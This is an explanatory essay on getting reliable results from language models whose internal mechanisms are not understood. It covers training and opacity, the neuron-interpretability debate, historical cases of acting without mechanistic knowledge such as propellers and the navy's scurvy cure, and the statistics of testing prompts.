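# Working with AI systems whose mechanisms are unknown

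## What is unknown about a learned system, and what can be known without it

Most AI systems in wide use today are learned systems, which means their behaviour comes from numbers that a training process has adjusted to fit data, rather than from rules that someone wrote by hand as in older programs. Engineers call such a system a model, and the best-known kind is the language model, which takes in text and produces text. Developers and users get useful work out of language models every day, yet nobody can fully explain what happens inside one to produce a particular answer. People rely instead on regularities, which are stable patterns between what they do to a system and what it then does. For example, a certain instruction tends to shorten the answers, and a certain kind of training data tends to improve the arithmetic. The mechanism, meaning the internal parts and steps that produce the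 behaviour and explain why the regularity holds, remains mostly unknown because of how developers make these models.

### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function made of small units called neurons. Stein and Raidl (2026) describe the basic design in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed formula to the sum. The architecture specifies how many neurons there are and how they connect, and training sets the weights. The weights and a few similar numbers are the model's parameters. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download, has about 32 billion parameters.

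Training starts with random weights. In the longest stage, pretraining, the network receives text and predicts, at each point, the next token (a word or part of a word). A loss function turns each prediction into an error score, called the loss. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. A procedure called gradient descent then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. The training program repeats this over trillions of tokens, and no person chooses any individual weight.

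A pretrained model is good at continuing text but less good at doing what a user asks. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates whole answers, a procedure scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The scores can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as running a piece of code.

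Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, while the prompt, the text it receives, changes. Part of the prompt may be a system prompt, which the developer sets for every conversation. Software cuts the text into tokens and converts them to numbers, the numbers pass through the layers of the network, and the last layer produces a token. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes how this cycle repeats until the tokens form a reply.

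The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software draws one token at random according to those scores. It divides each score by a setting called temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, so a higher temperature makes the draw more random. If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The leading token's probability rises to about 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 51% at 2. The same prompt can therefore give a good answer one time and a bad one the next with nothing changed, so a single reply is weak evidence about whether a prompt works.

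### What developers know, and what they do not

The people who train a model know its architecture and arithmetic, and they have every weight. They can also record what every neuron does while the model produces an answer. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* calls this "perfect information" and points out that most natural sciences start from a much worse position, since getting the data is a large part of their work. Users of a commercial model have far less information because the company usually keeps the weights private.

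The developers lack an account of why these weights produce this behaviour. If a model reads an email and gives the wrong date for a meeting, an engineer can print out every multiplication that led to the mistake. The printout will run to billions of lines, and none will be labelled as having to do with dates. The difficulty is that models are "grown, not built", in the words of Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*.

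Philosophers call this condition epistemic opacity. Paul Humphreys defined the term in 2009 in writing about computer simulations, and Durán (2025) reproduces the definition in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. A process is opaque to a person at a given time exactly when that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning the steps that matter for knowing whether to believe the result. Humphreys had mathematical proof in mind as the contrast. A mathematician can decide which steps of a proof matter for the theorem and check each of them, and this checking justifies the result. Nobody can do the same with the steps of a large computation.

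Under this definition, whether a process is opaque depends on the person and the time. A customer can be ignorant of parts of a model that the engineer who trained it understands, and a part that baffled every researcher in 2020 may have an accepted explanation later. Opacity also depends on which elements are relevant. A user deciding whether to trust a date does not need to know the value of each weight, but she may need to know whether the model took the date from the email or made it up. The definition does not measure how much a user is missing, because it requires knowledge of *all* the relevant elements and so classes a system as opaque whether she lacks one of them or nearly all.

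Humphreys argued in 2004 that computations are opaque because they run too fast for a human to examine each step, and that slowing one down enough would make it transparent in principle. He concluded that computational science has to stop insisting on transparency, and he later looked for justification in a high proportion of accurate outputs, a form of what philosophers call reliabilism. His point about speed fits a weather simulation, where each step applies an equation that a physicist wrote down for a reason. It fits a learned system less well. Someone with unlimited patience could follow every multiplication in Qwen3-32B and still not know why those particular weights give right answers, because no one chose them for a reason.

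Stein and Raidl also distinguish two kinds of opacity. Prediction opacity is ignorance of which real-world patterns the finished network encodes. Learning opacity is ignorance of how training produced that network, and it affects even designers who can watch the whole process. Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three features of training. Small differences in the random starting weights can grow into large differences later, each update depends on the results of earlier updates, and the course of training is sensitive to the data. Removing these features would change how such systems learn, so they suspect that some of the opacity is irreducible. One of their examples is grokking, in which a network that has long since memorised its training examples abruptly begins to get new ones right. Researchers discovered grokking by running the training, and explanations came later.

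### Four grades of knowledge

People can learn a good deal about what a model does without knowing how it works. In a hypothetical example, an office worker uses a language model to pull meeting dates out of emails, and it sometimes gets a date wrong. She adds a line to her prompt: "Before you give the date, copy out the sentence that contains it."

Over the next two weeks she notices fewer wrong dates. This observed pattern is some evidence, but there are other possible explanations. The company behind the model may have replaced it with a newer version that week, or the emails may have been shorter than usual. The drop may also be due to chance, because the model's outputs are randomly sampled.

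**A tested effect.** She takes 400 old emails whose dates she has checked herself and splits them at random into two halves. She runs both halves on the same model with the same settings, but adds the extra line to only one. The model gets 30 of 200 dates wrong without the line and 12 of 200 wrong with it. If the line had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large only about three times in a thousand. Because she split the emails at random and changed only the line, she can say that the line causes the drop in errors for this model and for emails like these.

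**A known range.** Next she repeats the test on emails in German, on long forwarded chains and on a different model. Suppose the line helps everywhere except in chains that mention several meetings, where the model often copies the wrong sentence. She now knows some of the conditions under which the regularity holds (philosophers of science call this its invariance), and she can avoid using the line on emails where it fails.

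She still does not know why the line works. The copied sentence may be easier for the later computation to use because it sits directly before the answer. Any longer reply might help, because the network performs more computation before it reaches the date. Or the instruction may resemble passages in the training data where careful answers follow. Knowing the mechanism would mean showing which internal computations carry the date from the email to the answer, and that disrupting them removes the benefit. With that knowledge, she might have predicted the trouble with several meetings.

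Her experiment gave her causal knowledge but not the mechanism. Knowing that an action has an effect without knowing what brings it about is called causal ignorance. It comes in degrees, and she can reduce it without examining the model's weights. Suppose she replaces the line with a request to copy out the *first* sentence of each email, and the errors return to their old level. A longer reply then cannot be the whole explanation, which counts heavily against one of her three candidates. By Humphreys's definition, the model is still as opaque to her as it was before the tests, so the word "opaque" alone is a poor guide to what a person can do with a system.

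Researchers may also reach these grades in a different order. For example, they may identify part of a mechanism in one model without knowing whether the behaviour it supports persists in another language.

### How opaque current models are

According to Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad*, leading figures in AI, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have acknowledged that they do not fully understand how language models internally organise and use what they have learned. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. The field has no agreed unit for measuring understanding, so the figure is best taken as an expert's impression that almost all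 of the work remains to be done.

Hilton was reacting to a much more hopeful claim from interpretability, the research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers had hoped early on to understand networks one neuron at a time, but then they found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that fired both for cats' faces and for the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neuron. If this is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study the network, usually by training a second network to do it.

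On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and co-authored the 2020 work that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both images share. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that bullet trains' noses and pool-table corners also activate the neuron, and that round shapes suppress it. A revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones during training. For example, a neuron in a language model that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy"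 and then "do it yourself".

A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, that about 7% have two related functions, and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

That 90% measures something different from the older figure of 1.7% that many readers compare it with. The older figure comes from 2023, when researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each neuron in GPT-2 XL. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanation captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity for only 5,203 of some 307,000 neurons. That was a test of prediction, on a different and much older model. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warned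 against treating the two numbers as a like-for-like jump. Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL, which allows a closer comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, though "one main meaning" is still a looser standard than the 2023 test.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to this looseness. As IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of Cammarata's examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning. Nanda doesn't think neural networks are completely opaque, and told Robert Wiblin in an interview that they are "only kind of a black box". His objection is a strong one because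 an inventive reader can find a common theme in almost any list. Hyperdimensional, in a passage sympathetic to Cammarata, describes an imaginary neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and warships, and explains it by supposing that they all come from Italy. Such a label is credible only if it predicts what else the neuron will fire for. The V shape seems to do this reasonably well. Systematic testing is needed to find out whether 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B would do as well, and Cammarata himself presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

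If the claim is true, it removes one reason for thinking that networks are unreadable in principle. Researchers could study neurons directly, and the work might speed up as it went on, because explanations of neighbouring neurons would constrain one another. But in a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, 2% to 4% would still leave between 40,000 and 80,000 poles unexplained. Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that neurons act in combination, so that one that recognises pointed objects may be harmless by itself but do something quite different when it fires together with another.

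A later measurement suggests how large those combinations are. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold because larger models have many more neurons. The result comes from a blog post and doesn't show what the neurons mean. If it holds up, explaining a single token in a larger model involves reading far more neurons, however clear each one is.

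A complete set of neuron labels might show the office worker that certain neurons respond to dates and others to quoted text. To learn why copying out the sentence reduces her errors, someone would still have to trace how those neurons affect one another between the email and the answer, and then interfere with them to check. Only experiments comparing internal with external methods can show whether that effort would give her better control than her 400 emails did.

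## How people have acted well without knowing why

The office worker who tested her prompt on 400 emails was doing what people did long before computers. Engineers designed propellers, navies prevented scurvy, and doctors prescribed some drugs before anyone could explain why their methods worked. Scientists have since found most of the explanations, so these cases show where ignorance of the mechanism did harm and where it made little difference.

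### The driver and the throttle

In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo imagined someone running speed tests with a car on a flat, dry road. The tester could record the car's maximum speed at each position of the gas pedal and find a very accurate relation between the two, which a driver could use to hold whatever speed she wanted. Haavelmo still advised against this method for anyone who wanted to understand cars, because the relation doesn't explain how the car works inside and may fail as soon as some working part changes.

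A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the engine pushes the car forward with a force F that depends only on the pedal, and air resistance pushes back with a force of kv², where v is the speed and k is a constant. The car stops accelerating when the two forces are equal, so its speed on a flat road settles at v = √(F/k). If k is 0.5 and the pedal position gives 450 newtons, the speed is 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h. On a 3% uphill slope, gravity also pulls a 1,000 kg car back with a force of about 294 newtons. That leaves 156 newtons to overcome air resistance, so the same pedal position gives only about 64 km/h. The tester's table has no entry for slopes because the slope never varied during the tests. Someone who knew the forces could have worked out the new speed without another test.

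Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the degree that it would still hold if other parts of the system changed. A table that predicts a car's speed from the position of the pedal has little autonomy because it depends on the engine, the tyres and the road, while the laws of friction hold whatever the engine is doing. He also distinguished autonomy from a good record, because a relation may persist in the data for years only because nothing disturbed the conditions it depends on. A long run of successes can therefore be weaker evidence than it looks.

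Autonomy is much the same as invariance, and the philosopher James Woodward gave the best-known account of invariance in 2003. On his interventionist view, one thing causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second, in at least some circumstances. The intervention must affect the outcome only through the thing it changes, and it must be independent of the outcome's other causes. Moving a speedometer's needle with a finger doesn't change the car's speed, even though needle and speed agree almost perfectly in any record. Pressing the pedal does change the speed, so the pedal is a cause. Woodward treats invariance as a matter of degree, so the pedal table counts as causal knowledge even though it holds only over a narrow range of conditions.

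The independence requirement matters because ordinary records often violate it. In a car with cruise control, the throttle opens on every hill and the speed hardly changes. An observer with only those records might conclude that the throttle doesn't affect speed. The tests on the flat road avoid this mistake because the tester moves the pedal for reasons unrelated to the slope.

Knowing how the engine works does little to help a driver control her speed if she stays on flat roads in the same car. Once the road starts to climb, she needs either that knowledge or more tests.

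### A wheel that got faster

Haavelmo's tester at least set out to find a relation, but people can also improve a device without any of them finding one. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment that tried to show this in the laboratory. Students in Lille, France, had to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as quickly as possible. Each of the wheel's four spokes carried a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, which gives 12⁴ = 20,736 possible settings. The time depended on the wheel's moment of inertia and its centre of mass. Moving the weights closer to the axle lowers the moment of inertia, which makes the wheel easier to spin. Putting more of the weight high up and towards the downhill side gives the wheel a better start.

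The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts and could see the previous student's last two settings and their speeds. Afterwards, each student predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. Over 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. That cut the descent from about 29 seconds to 25, and the best possible time was a little over 23. The average score on this test of understanding was 4.60 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth.

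A research group in Lyon doubted the test. The group's blog post, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, explains that the Lille students could also answer "no difference", which was never correct. Someone guessing on all ten questions would score 3.3 on average with three possible answers and 5 with two. A flaw that lowers every generation's score would not by itself make a rising trend look flat, but it could make a small rise hard to detect, and so could having only ten questions. The Lyon group rebuilt the wheel, dropped the "no difference" answer and wrote two tests of 24 items. This time understanding rose along with speed. *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) concluded that people need technical reasoning, the ability to reason about physical objects, to acquire and improve what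 others pass on to them.

A third group, in Gothenburg, ran the experiment again with 90 participants and found a problem with the measure both sides had used. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) report that scores on the ten pairs rose slightly but were unrelated to how fast a person's wheels were. However, the written explanations that participants left for their successors improved over the first four generations, and people with better explanations tended to build faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues point out that the participants had practised building wheels, while the test asked them to compare finished ones. The claim that understanding stayed flat therefore depends partly on how the experimenters measured it.

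Poor understanding is also different from no understanding. The researcher Olivier Morin told Scientific American, in *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, that learners do not tinker at random. He noted that the Lille students avoided settings that would have reduced both acceleration and speed. Derex and his co-authors accept that reasoning plays some part, but Boyd thinks the evidence on balance favours cultural transmission as the main source of improvement.

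*The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, by Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, reports two experiments with 900 online participants. One group saw a simulated wheel. A second group saw only four abstract sliders, with the same hidden rules determining the payment for each setting. For a third group, the computer shuffled the payments, so each setting had a fixed payment unrelated to those of neighbouring settings. Payments rose over the generations even in the third group, where there was nothing to understand and people could improve only by keeping settings that happened to pay well.

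In the first experiment, people with hidden rules earned about 11 pence more per attempt, out of a maximum of 40, than people with shuffled payments. Part of this advantage was a head start, because many people began with all four weights at equal distances, and in that version such wheels always rolled. The second experiment removed the head start, and the advantage fell to about 4 pence, most of it gained in the first three generations. Saral and colleagues take this to mean that a rough causal idea helps people find a promising region but helps less with the final adjustments. Knowing that the device was a wheel and watching it roll did not raise earnings further.

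Explanations can also narrow the range of things people try. In the Lille experiment, students in another 14 chains could pass on a written theory as well as their settings. Their wheels improved at a similar rate to those in the chains that passed on only settings. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both relevant properties, and 18 received one that covered neither. Those whose inherited theory covered one property came to understand that property better and the other one worse, probably because they stopped trying wheels that would have revealed the other property's effect.

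Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration* (2025), tested this effect by giving theories of known quality to 160 of 200 participants. None of the 40 people without a theory worked out the fully correct one after their trials, while 45% of those who received it could state it at the end. But 30% of the people who received a misleading theory also repeated it, although they had watched their own wheels roll. They tried as many different settings as everyone else, but in a different part of the range. Derex and colleagues mention a similar case from the early days of jet engines. An arbitrary decision about where to attach the turbine blades caused the disc holding them to overheat, and engineers responded with a heavier, more expensive and less reliable steel. It took them almost a decade to find that they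 could move the attachment point instead.

These laboratory tasks are artificial, and some of the Gothenburg participants did not at first notice the real wheel in front of them. But evidence from outside the laboratory points in a similar direction. *Cultural evolution* (2021), an article in *Current Biology*, discusses a study of the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, whose hunters make effective bows without fully understanding the mechanics.

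Selection without understanding worked in these experiments because the participants got a measured result within seconds and the wheel stayed the same down the chain. In their second experiment, Saral and colleagues changed the task by making one weight heavier and asking for the slowest wheel that would still roll. The best positions for the top, right, bottom and left weights changed from 5, 3, 1 and 1 to 11, 6, 12 and 8, so anyone who had memorised the first answer would have had to start again. People who could see that the device was a wheel tended to shift the weight in the right direction on their first attempt, towards the downhill side for speed and the uphill side for slowness.

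*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes the general argument using manioc, a root that can release cyanide unless people process it carefully. Cooks can follow the traditional steps for generations without knowing the reason for them. If the usual materials run out or the environment changes, a cook who knows the reason can judge much better which steps she can alter. She could also try a shortened recipe, but low doses of cyanide may take years to cause visible harm, so the result would come too late to guide her.

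### Propellers without a theory of propellers

Engineers can rely less on conditions staying the same if they vary those conditions themselves. In 1990, the aeronautical engineer and historian Walter Vincenti described how William Durand and Everett Lesley did this at Stanford University between 1916 and 1926. Aircraft designers needed to choose propellers. Physicists knew the basic laws of moving air, but nobody could use them to calculate a particular propeller's performance accurately enough to design with.

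Durand and Lesley instead used parameter variation, which means measuring a device's performance repeatedly while systematically changing its defining features or the conditions in which it runs. They began by testing wooden model propellers, three feet across, in a wind tunnel. A propeller's pitch ratio is the distance it would move forward in one turn if it cut through the air like a screw through wood, divided by its diameter. They gave this ratio three values and four other blade features two values each. Testing every combination required 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 propellers, each run over a range of speeds. A designer could then look up or interpolate the performance of a propeller nobody had built.

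Designers also had to use tests on a small model to predict how a full-size propeller would perform, and a little theory helped them do it. Dimensional analysis, which works out how quantities can combine from their units alone, suggests that propellers of the same shape should have nearly the same efficiency whenever the ratio V/(nD) is the same. V is the forward speed, n the number of turns per second and D the diameter. For example, a three-foot model turning 30 times a second in a wind of 60 feet per second has a ratio of 60/(30 × 3), or 0.67. A nine-foot propeller turning 20 times a second on an aircraft flying at 120 feet per second has the same ratio. An engineer can therefore use the model's efficiency to predict the full-size propeller's without calculating how the air flows around either.

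The prediction depends on the assumption that nothing outside the ratio matters much. In this example, the tips of the model's blades turn at about 280 feet per second and those of the full-size propeller at about 565, roughly half the speed of sound. Air starts to behave differently as blades approach the speed of sound, and slower tests cannot reveal the change. Durand and Lesley later tested the assumption by comparing their model results with measurements of full-size propellers in flight.

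Parameter variation extends the range over which a regularity is known to hold, but engineers have to choose which features to vary. A feature that nobody thinks of stays constant in every test, as the slope did in Haavelmo's. The number of combinations to test also grows quickly, since each extra feature with two values doubles it, and 20 such features would give more than a million. Partial knowledge of the mechanism is most useful here for deciding which features to leave out. Durand and Lesley, for example, used dimensional analysis to combine three quantities into one, which left them fewer to vary.

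### When a doubtful association is worth acting on

Durand and Lesley could make hundreds of measurements before a designer relied on them. Animals and people often have to act on much weaker evidence. In 2009 the biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko worked out when natural selection would favour acting on an association that may be false.

Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass, which may or may not come from a predator. Let p be the probability that it does, b the benefit of fleeing from a real predator, and c the cost of fleeing, which the animal pays in either case. Fleeing brings b − c with probability p, and −c with probability 1 − p. The average result is

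p(b − c) + (1 − p)(−c) = pb − c.

If staying put has a value of zero, fleeing is worthwhile when pb > c, where p is the chance that the association is real, b is the benefit of fleeing if it is, and c is the downside of fleeing.

If escaping a predator is worth 100 units to an animal and running away uses up 2, the animal should flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 2%. If a rustle means a 5% chance of a predator, fleeing gains the animal an average of 5 − 2 = 3 units, even though 95% of its flights are unnecessary. Foster and Kokko concluded that behaviour which looks superstitious is an inevitable part of adaptive behaviour. They expected such errors to be most common when the probability of a real link is low to moderate, since very strong associations are rarely wrong and very weak ones are rarely worth acting on. A user who keeps a doubtful phrase in her prompt because it has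 almost no downside is making the same trade-off.

We can use the same arithmetic to calculate the value of better knowledge. Suppose half of the rustles come from short grass, where there are never predators, and half from tall grass, where the chance of a predator is 10%. For an animal that can't tell them apart, the overall chance is 5%, and always fleeing gains it 3 units per rustle. An animal that can tell them apart flees only from tall grass and gains 10 − 2 = 8 units half of the time, or 4 per rustle. The ability to distinguish them is therefore worth 1 unit per rustle, and if acquiring it would take more than that, the animal does better to keep fleeing from every rustle. Even to distinguish them, the animal needs only a more precise pattern of where predators are, not an explanation of how they move through grass.

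People who use this condition to defend a habit can overlook what the habit displaces. Even a remedy that takes little effort leaves people worse off if it replaces a better one. Defenders of a habit can also treat p as fixed, although the association may weaken while the habit continues. Both problems arose with the British navy's remedy for scurvy.

### The cure that stopped working

Scurvy killed sailors on long voyages for centuries. In May 1747 James Lind, the surgeon of HMS *Salisbury*, chose 12 sailors with similar symptoms, gave them the same basic diet and divided them into pairs. Each pair received a different daily treatment: cider, diluted sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, a spiced paste, or two oranges and a lemon. The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of the two men eating it was fit for duty. The other recovered better than the remaining patients, and Lind had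 him nurse them.

Lind's scurvy trial was very small, with two men on each of six treatments. If all the treatments had been useless and Lind had assigned them by lot, the two men who recovered best would still have been on the same treatment one time in 11. He did not assign them by lot, since he gave sea water to two of the sickest men. The speed of the recovery makes the result more convincing than that calculation suggests, but Lind drew no simple conclusion from it. He still thought that scurvy had several causes, and he recommended preserving citrus juice by heating it into a syrup, which destroys much of the vitamin C that we now know cures scurvy. The navy began issuing lemon juice generally in 1795, and scurvy became rare on its ships.

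In the 1860s the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from British colonies in the West Indies. The change looked harmless at the time because people often used the words "lemon" and "lime" interchangeably, and many doctors thought that the acid in the juice prevented scurvy. Lime juice is at least as acidic as lemon juice, so this theory gave them no reason to doubt it. But lime juice contains much less vitamin C, and the navy's suppliers lost most of that in processing and storage.

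Sailors stayed healthy because steamships had shortened their voyages. Scurvy takes months to develop, and crews now reached port and ate fresh food before it could appear. They would have returned healthy whether or not the juice worked, so the navy's growing record of success was almost no evidence about the juice. The ration's low price had made it a good bet under Foster and Kokko's condition, but also gave people little reason to check it again.

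Polar expeditions were the exception, since they lasted long enough for a useless remedy to fail. Scurvy struck the British Arctic Expedition of 1875–76 although it carried lime juice. An official inquiry blamed the commander for sending out sledging parties without the juice, which was reasonable, but it did not question the juice itself. As such failures accumulated, some doctors gave up on citrus fruit and argued that scurvy came from poisons in badly preserved meat. Robert Scott's first Antarctic expedition set out in 1901 with a doctor who held this view, and its members got scurvy too. People who had seen lemons work and limes fail could have suspected a difference between the fruits, but by then hardly anyone remembered the switch from lemons to limes.

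If the navy had understood the mechanism, it would have foreseen the problem before changing suppliers, but a suitable test would have been enough to catch the mistake afterwards. Such a test became possible in 1907, when Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich in Norway found that guinea pigs could get scurvy. Most animals make their own vitamin C, so earlier researchers had no convenient animal to test on. In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues at the Lister Institute in London fed guinea pigs measured amounts of different juices and found that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was practically useless. Chemists did not identify vitamin C until 1932. After that, manufacturers could measure it in each batch of juice without testing the juice on animals.

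## Finding prompts that work, by hand and by automatic search

Most people find a working prompt by trial and error. Someone who wants a model to sort customer complaints by topic writes an instruction, runs it on a few complaints and reads the results. If one is wrong, she changes a phrase or adds a line, runs the prompt again, and keeps the change if the answer looks better. After a few weeks the prompt may have 30 lines, each of which seemed to help when she added it.

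She gets feedback within seconds, as the wheel builders in Lille did, but hers is much less reliable. A wheel with the same weights rolls at nearly the same speed every time, while a model's answers vary from run to run.

### How trial and error produces false beliefs

Suppose the prompt sorts one difficult complaint correctly 70% of the time. She sees it fail, adds "Be very careful" and tries again. Even if the new line does nothing, the second try has a 70% chance of being right, and if it is, she will probably conclude that she has fixed the prompt. To find out whether the line helped, she would need to run the old prompt on the same complaint a few more times for comparison, but few people do this with a prompt they have just seen fail. The problem is systematic because people edit their prompts after failures and leave them alone after successes. Statisticians call this regression to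 the mean. An unusually bad result tends to be followed by a better one, whatever anyone does in between.

Comparing several versions on a few examples causes a different mistake. Suppose she writes ten prompts that are each right on 70% of complaints, and tries each on five complaints. The chance that a given prompt gets all five right is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − (1 − 0.17)¹⁰, or about 84%. A prompt with a perfect score would look better than the others, but it would still be right on only about 70% of new complaints.

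Useless lines also tend to stay in a prompt because deleting one feels risky and keeping it seems harmless. Lines that people add to stop an unwanted behaviour are especially likely to stay, since every day without the behaviour looks like evidence that the line works.

### A paired test

The office worker in the earlier example tested her line by splitting 400 emails into two groups. She could have learned more from the same number of runs with a paired test, which runs the old prompt and the new one on the same tasks.

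Suppose the old prompt gets 140 of 200 tasks right and the new one gets 148, a gain of 4 percentage points. The 180 tasks with the same result under both prompts don't help to decide between them. Of the other 20, the new prompt fixed 14 and broke 6. If the change to the prompt made no difference, each of those 20 tasks would be as likely to be a fix as a break, and the chance of 14 or more fixes would be 5.8%. A split at least this uneven in either direction is twice as likely, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.12 in the exact version of McNemar's test.

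This result is not statistically significant by the usual convention, which requires p to be below 0.05. If one of the six breaks had been a fix, p would have been 0.04. Pairing still helped a good deal. Two separate groups of 200 tasks with the same scores would have given a p-value of about 0.37, because one group might have contained easier tasks.

The test doesn't show that the line is useless either, since the data are consistent with a true gain between about zero and about 8 points. If fixes and breaks continued at the same rates, she would need roughly 500 tasks to have an 80% chance of a significant result. Until then, her decision depends on Foster and Kokko's condition, and a short line with a fair chance of a 4-point gain may well be worth keeping.

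Even a sound test will give a false positive if someone runs it often enough. When testing 20 useless prompt lines at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The remedy is to test the winning line once more on fresh tasks.

### Formatting and scoring

A significant result may also depend on a detail that nobody varied. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting that doesn't affect a prompt's meaning, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label like "Passage". For each of 53 tasks, they sampled ten formats and measured the spread, the gap in accuracy between the best format and the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points, but individual spreads reached 76 points with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B.

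Formatting also affected which of two models looked better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant in paired tests on 1,000 examples. Two careful researchers could therefore publish opposite conclusions because of a formatting difference as small as using a colon instead of a dash.

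Those models are now outdated, and later work has questioned how researchers measured the effect. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). They traced much of the apparent sensitivity to the scoring. A program that looks for the exact word "sport" will mark "athletics" wrong, so if rewording the prompt leads the model to use a synonym, the lower score looks like a loss of ability. Another common method scores the permitted answer to which the model gives the highest probability, instead of the answer it writes. Sclar and colleagues used this method for most of their results, so the criticism applies to them, but tests on newer models can't show how much of the old spread it would explain.

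Researchers have not settled the question. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still treats sensitivity as a documented problem, though some of the evidence it reviews, such as a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, comes from old models. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the order of the examples in a prompt can change accuracy a great deal, but that models that can take in hundreds of examples become much less sensitive to it. When a prompt seems to perform badly, it helps to read some of the failed answers before rewriting the prompt, because the scoring rule may be at fault.

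### Popular advice under controlled tests

In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested some common prompting advice by asking models the same questions many times. Their main test was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Newer models have replaced the ones they used, so the exact scores matter less than how well the advice worked across models.

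The best-known advice is to tell the model to think step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues found that Google's PaLM 2-L solved 34.0% of a set of school maths problems with no instruction and 71.8% with "Let's think step by step". Two years later, in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tried the instruction on eight models, with 25 attempts per question. Ordinary models gained 4.4 to 13.5 points, though the smallest gain was not statistically significant. Among reasoning models, which developers train to write out long workings before they answer, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3 points and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3, while answers took 20% to 80% longer.

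Most users should have expected a smaller gain than even 13.5 points, because the control prompt told the models to answer directly without any explanation. Many of the models wrote out some reasoning unless told not to, so adding the instruction to an ordinary prompt changed less. The average also does not show a loss of consistency. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly on all 25 attempts fell by 17.2 points.

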